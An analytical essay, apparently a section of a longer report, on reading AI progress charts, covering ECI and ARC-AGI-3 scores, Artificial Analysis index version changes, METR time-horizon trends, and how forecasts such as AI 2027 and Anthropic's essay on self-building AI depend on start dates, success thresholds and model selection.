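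Both sides were therefore right about different periods. The ECI supports the impression that GPT-5 was a small advance on the best model of four months earlier, but not the conclusion some people drew that AI progress had slowed since GPT-4. Comparing only the numbered GPT models attributes all the gains of o1 and o3 to GPT-5, because OpenAI had released those two models under other names.

Reasoning models explain much of the difference. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024, models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year. At that rate, they would have gained 14 or 15 points in 29 months, roughly the same as the 0.6 units between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Someone who expected the next GPT to come from more of the usual training, and judged it on that basis, would have missed most of the change.

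The comparison of 1.0 with 0.6 is uncertain. GPT-4's 90% interval is 121 to 130, so the gap to GPT-5 could be anywhere from 20 to 29 points, and scores for GPT-3 are less reliable than those for GPT-4. The two gaps also come mostly from different benchmarks, because the ones that separate GPT-3 from GPT-4 are too easy for GPT-5. Comparing the gaps' sizes assumes that the scale means the same thing at both ends, which Lewis disputes.

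### ARC-AGI-3 and the ECI in 2026

In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI model at the time scored 0.5%. By early September, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, about 125 times as much. Meanwhile, the ECI kept rising at its usual pace, gaining about 15 points a year between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and Astra, which scored 166.

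The logistic curve explains part of the contrast, as it would on any steep benchmark. The logarithm of the odds of success gives a calmer picture than the percentages:

| Model | Release | Score | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 0.5 |

In percentage points, progress seems to have accelerated sharply. The score rose by 30 points in the five and a half months between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, and by another 32 in the next six weeks. In log odds, it rose at a nearly steady pace, by 0.8 a month in the first period and 1.0 a month in the second.

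However, the curve can't explain why that pace was so fast. The ECI frontier rises by about 9 points in seven months. On a benchmark as steep as the original ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, that gain would have raised a score of 0.5% to only about 3%. Reaching 62.7% would have taken about 28 points, or nearly two years of progress. For both measures to fit the same equation, ARC-AGI-3 would need a slope of about 0.65, three times that of ARC-AGI.

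ARC-AGI-3 could be that steep if its games all depend on the same few skills. Models may also have improved much faster at this kind of task than at most others. ARC Prize builds tests that people find easy and current models fail, so scores on a new test start near zero. Developers who released models later had seen the format and could train for similar tasks. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

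A change like this barely moves an index that averages many tests. If ARC-AGI-3 were one of 59 equally weighted benchmarks and implied a gain of 28 points while the others each implied 9, the index would rise by 9.3. The steady line is therefore good evidence that the general pace didn't jump in 2026, but it can't rule out a sudden advance in one ability.

The software around the model also affected the result. On the same day, ARC Prize measured Astra at 62.7% with its standard software and at 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed to help the model manage the information it keeps in view. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the like-for-like one because it uses the standard software for every developer's models. The gap between the two scores is about 6.4 in log odds, which is larger than the rise from Opus 4.6 to Astra. Its exact size is uncertain, because log odds are very sensitive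 to small errors so close to 100%. An analyst who compared the March score with the 99.9% would mix the models' progress with the effect of the change in software.

### Two versions of one index

At its launch in early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. A few days later, it scored 53 because Artificial Analysis had moved the index to version 4.3, which put every model on a new scale.

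Changing the tests in an index can easily produce a fall like this. Suppose a model averages 61% across an index's ten tests. If the index's makers replace two tests on which the model scores 95% with two harder ones on which it scores 55%, its average falls to 53%. Replacing saturated tests is good practice, but index scores from before and after the change can't be compared directly.

The new version also changed the models' relative positions. Launch reports put Astra about five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the two had the same score and that Astra cost about 40% as much per task. Rounding could hide a difference of at most a point, and stretching or shifting a scale can't turn a five-point gap into a tie, so the index must have changed what counts toward a high score.

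Astra's results on individual tests show why the mix matters. Artificial Analysis reports that on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose only modestly. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks, Astra was about 90 rating points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, enough to win about 63% of direct comparisons. Astra's advance over GPT-5.6 Sol will therefore look much larger on an index that gives more weight to avoiding false answers than on one that rewards only correct answers.

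Artificial Analysis also publishes an index for coding agents. At Astra's launch, the company said that its two main indices gave different results for the model, as quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. On the coding index, Astra made large gains and matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at lower cost. On the Intelligence Index, it performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone could have used these figures to argue either that OpenAI had made a large advance or that it had made almost none.

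Plotting the index over time without adjusting for the change of version would make the record score appear to fall by several points in a week. A model that later scored 58 on the new version would look weaker than Astra, which scored 61 on the old one, even though it would be five points ahead of Astra on the same tests.

Statisticians who maintain price indices often handle such breaks by splicing, which uses items measured on both versions to convert one scale into the other. Here the conversion depends on which model is used. Astra's score fell 8 points in the change, while Fable 5.1's fell about 13, from about 66 to 53. A new score of 58 therefore converts to 66 on the old scale using Astra, but to about 71 using Fable 5.1. Using many models would average out some of this difference, but no single conversion is right for all of them, because the two versions measure somewhat different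 things. It is safer to score old and new models on one version and draw the trend from those scores alone.

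## Trend charts in public forecasts and advocacy

Most people see AI trends in forecasts, company essays and social media posts, where a chart supports an argument about the future. METR's chart of time horizons is the most common. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, an April 2026 feature in The Indian Express, describes the chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors.

Some popular accounts misread the vertical axis of the time-horizon chart. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, presents the chart as showing how long AI can work before it starts making mistakes, nearly an hour for the best systems. That hour is how long the tasks take people, and AI models usually finish them much faster. The estimate is also for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. At an 80% success rate, the best model on the chart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon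 of only 15 minutes.

### AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI systems overtake the best human programmers in 2027 and then speed up AI research. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain how the group arrived at the date. One of their two models starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025 and extends METR's trend to the horizon they think a "superhuman coder" would need.

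The AI 2027 timelines forecast used a doubling time of 4.5 months for the length of tasks AI can complete, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Available estimates included seven months since 2019, 3.5 months since 2024, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified. The forecast also gave a 40% to 45% chance that growth would be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

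Jurkovic's central estimate for the horizon needed was about 250 hours, or six weeks of work. Reaching that from 15 minutes requires ten doublings, which take 45 months at a steady 4.5 months each. If each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, they take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1, or about 29 months. The table applies the same calculations to other doubling times. It leaves out the forecast's other adjustments, such as AI speeding up its own development.

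| Doubling time at the start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | End of 2030 | End of 2028 |
| 4.5 months (the forecast's choice) | Late 2028 | Summer 2027 |
| 3.5 months (trend since 2024) | Early 2028 | Early 2027 |

Changing the trend's start date moves the forecast by two or three years, and changing the shape of the curve moves it by one or two. Lifland thought that AI might need a horizon of ten working years on METR's tasks, because the tasks could be a poor guide to real jobs. That requirement adds more than two years if the horizon doubles steadily every 4.5 months. It adds only about eight months if each doubling is quicker than the last, so on that curve even a large disagreement about the required horizon has little effect on the forecast.

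In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, AI Futures Project acknowledges how much the start date matters. The trend since 2019 reaches a one-month horizon in 2030, while the trend since 2024, which the group calls more speculative, reaches it in 2027. The group also says that 2027 was the most likely single year in its full model. The median dates were later: October 2027 for Jurkovic, December 2028 for Lifland and January 2032 for a group of three professional forecasters.

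In May 2025, Lifland changed the time-horizon model, which moved its median from August 2027 to February 2029. The biggest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns in research, which added 13 months. None of the changes came from new time-horizon measurements. Members of the group have said they had mostly formed their views before METR published its chart, so the chart is better seen as support for the forecast than as its source.

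### Fourteen tasks

When METR released its result for Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, a forum post argued that people were reading far too much into the chart. That year, the horizons of leading models were mostly between one and four hours, and METR's data included only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but failed the only six tasks that take two to four hours, which came mostly from cybersecurity contests. Those failures lowered its horizon to 59 minutes.

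The post also objected that METR had published descriptions of the tasks, so a company could train its models on similar ones, even without meaning to influence the chart. It added that the exponential trend seemed to follow almost automatically from the logistic curve. The post reproduced the trend from each model's overall accuracy, without using information about which tasks the model had solved.

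A METR researcher replied by replacing the logistic curve with a straight line. The trend was still exponential, although some models' error bars became very wide. Another commenter estimated success separately around each task length, with almost no assumption about the curve's shape, and found a similar trend with wider intervals. Someone else pointed out that the fit doesn't use release dates, so the trend would have flattened with any curve if models had stopped solving new tasks for several months.

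The post's author accepted that the logistic curve probably didn't matter much. But the replies don't answer the objections about the number of tasks or their subjects, because every refit used the same tasks.

The small sample matters more for short-term trends than for long-term ones. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its measured rate on 14 tasks has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. At the usual steepness of METR's curves, an error of that size shifts the estimated horizon by almost one doubling. Horizons doubled about 13 times between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, so an error of one doubling hardly affects the long-run trend. They doubled only a little more than twice between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, so the same error would change the apparent pace of progress in 2025 by about 40%. The true error is probably smaller, because all the models attempted the same tasks and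 some of their errors cancel out.

### What Kwa stands by

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, responded to critics and enthusiasts in a note that METR published in January 2026. He stood by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the extrapolation that puts a one-month horizon in 2030, and he considered these more important than any model's exact horizon. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

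Kwa also rejects the idea that people can hand over any task shorter than a model's horizon. Some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Horizons also differ hugely between activities. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

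Kwa defends the conclusions that the shortage of long tasks affects least. He is less sure about the recent acceleration, because METR had only estimates of how long most of its longer tasks take humans. His defence therefore supports a forecast based on the trend since 2019 more than one based on the trend since 2024. But the slower trend since 2019 also has a problem, because horizons grew much faster than that in the nine months before his note.

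### Anthropic's "When AI builds itself"

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses METR's results to argue that AI might soon be able to develop its own successors. It says that the length of task AI can "reliably" complete is doubling every four months, compared with every seven months previously. It gives three examples: four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

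These examples don't show growth speeding up after March 2024. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. If we use METR's estimate of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the increases are 15-fold and 12-fold. The evidence for acceleration comes from comparing the whole period with earlier years. The last figure, for Opus 4.6, is also very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours and concludes that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be a statistical artefact.

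"Reliably" is a misleading word for these figures because, according to a footnote, they refer to 50% success. The footnote adds that the trend looks the same at 80%. That is right about the growth rate, but the horizons at 80% are much shorter, at roughly one hour for Opus 4.6.

This makes a large difference to Anthropic's prediction that in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks. The table extends both horizons from February 2026 to the end of 2027, counting a week as 40 hours.

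| Success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 14 weeks | Between 2 and 3 weeks |
| 80% | Just over 1 week | About 1 day |

At 50% success, the prediction holds even at the slower pace. At 80%, it falls short even at the faster one.

Anthropic also reports a trend in research judgement. It took 129 moments when researchers had gone off course and asked Claude models what to do next. A separate Claude model judged Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researchers' choices had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic warns that the first comparison isn't a fair contest between people and AI. The rise to 64% is evidence that newer models are better at this kind of decision, but not that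 they have overtaken researchers.

The essay acknowledges that its exponential trends could turn out to be S-curves. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because none of the trends it measures has started to bend. But an S-curve also looks exponential in its early stages, so the lack of a bend so far is weak evidence about when growth will slow.

### Choosing the models

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects METR's 80% horizons to the end of 2030. Its trend uses only models with "gpt" in their names, 10 of the 32 in the dataset, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. This filter excludes o1 and o3, which OpenAI also made, and includes gpt-oss-120b, which did not set a record.

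Selecting models with "gpt" in their names may not have changed the slope much, because the first and last record-setters in the data both qualify. The chart also shows all 32 models, with the selected ones in red. But a model's name is a poor reason to include it in a trend for AI in general. A line through the record-setters from every company would be easier to justify.

Including unreleased models can change the measured trend. In a November 2026 study of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a simple extrapolation puts AI that fully develops its own successors less than a year away. He accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with a single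 jump at Mythos Preview. Adding internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times, and he argues that this rules out that reading.

A chart of progress inside a company should include internal models, but an analyst has to date all the models the same way. Suppose a company finishes each model two months before releasing it. A series that runs from one model's release to another's completion 10 months later covers 12 months of progress, so it overstates the pace by 20%. An error of that size couldn't produce a doubling by itself. Anthropic's redaction of the study's analysis of bottlenecks is a bigger problem for Zvi's extrapolation, because outsiders would need that analysis to judge whether the faster pace can continue.

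### Sceptical charts and readings

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's chart provides almost no information about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. A computer scores all the tasks, none involves dealing with other people or AI agents, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

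One way to test the first objection is to compare METR's tidier tasks with its messier ones, as Jurkovic did in *Timelines Forecast*. For tasks shorter than an hour, the best success rate on the messier ones was about 60%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. An OpenAI model had passed that level on the tidier ones 15 months earlier. For longer tasks, the gap was about seven months. Messiness makes tasks harder for AI, but models were improving on both kinds. This only partly answers Witkin, because a computer could score even the messier tasks.

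#### Records of real work

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) uses records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. Horizons estimated from the ECI and METR's data were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

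The records are valuable because they cover work people actually wanted done. But part of the gap may depend on whose working time is used to measure task length. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect its own experts' speed, correcting for a difference as large as that between the speeds of METR's contractors and its code maintainers would shrink the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam allows for a tenfold difference, which would still leave a gap of more than threefold.

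The evidence that progress is slower than forecast is weaker than the evidence about the current level. Naam's main comparison for OpenAI covers only June to October 2026, about long enough for one doubling at the pace many forecasts assume. Staff may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Google has published figures for only one period, which isn't enough to show a trend.

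Naam's own figures show that METR's measure has kept up with the doubling time behind AI 2027. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about four hours for Mythos Preview. That is four doublings in a little over 13 months, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks during that time. AI can therefore improve quickly on METR's tasks and still fail at much office work.

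In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's time-horizon chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

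#### From papers to headlines

Claims can change as people summarise and share research. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complain that METR's blog and tweets dropped the careful qualifications of its technical report. Similarly, Ge and colleagues write in the abstract of their sceptical paper that the data don't support exponential growth, but in the main text they call continued exponential growth plausible. Someone who quoted only the abstract would make a stronger claim than the paper's evidence allows.

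A reused chart can also lose its context without being used to support a stronger claim. Hanania reused Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to answer a critic who had cited METR and the ECI as evidence of rapid progress. Hanania said only that such graphs can be misleading, a milder claim than Naam's title.

In May 2026, Marcus guessed that Mythos Preview would score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how many online jobs AI can complete. That prediction could be proven wrong, so it is easier to judge than a general warning about exponentials. He also compared AI progress to a baby's weight, which doubles in the first months but doesn't keep doubling. This comparison shows only that growth has to slow at some point.

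### Choices forced by missing data

Naam used hardly any Anthropic data because Anthropic hadn't published comparable records. METR relied on estimated times for many long tasks because timing people is expensive. Gaps like these can bias a chart in either direction, but analysts couldn't have filled them with the available data. By contrast, anyone using METR's data could choose an 80% success threshold instead of 50%, start the trend in 2019 instead of 2024, or include models without "gpt" in their names.

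Working out how much a choice changes the conclusion is more useful than guessing why someone made it. Even a free choice that helps an argument isn't evidence of a wish to mislead, and several choices worked against the people who made them. Anthropic's high figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its second year of progress look slower. Naam raised OpenAI's horizon to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, which narrowed the gap he was trying to show. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a slower doubling time than the latest data suggested.

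### Questions to ask about a trend chart

- What does the vertical axis measure? Banyan Hill mistook the time people need for the time AI can keep working.
- What counts as success? Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%.
- Would an earlier start date change the conclusion? For the AI Futures Project, it moved the one-month horizon from 2027 to 2030.
- Which models are missing, and could the analyst have included them? The "gpt" filter left out o3, which was in the dataset, while Naam had no comparable records from Anthropic.
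- How much data covers the period in question? METR had 14 tasks in the range that mattered most in 2025, and Naam's comparison of growth rates covers four months.
- Does the chart support a claim about the current level, the rate of progress or both? Naam's records are much stronger evidence about the level.
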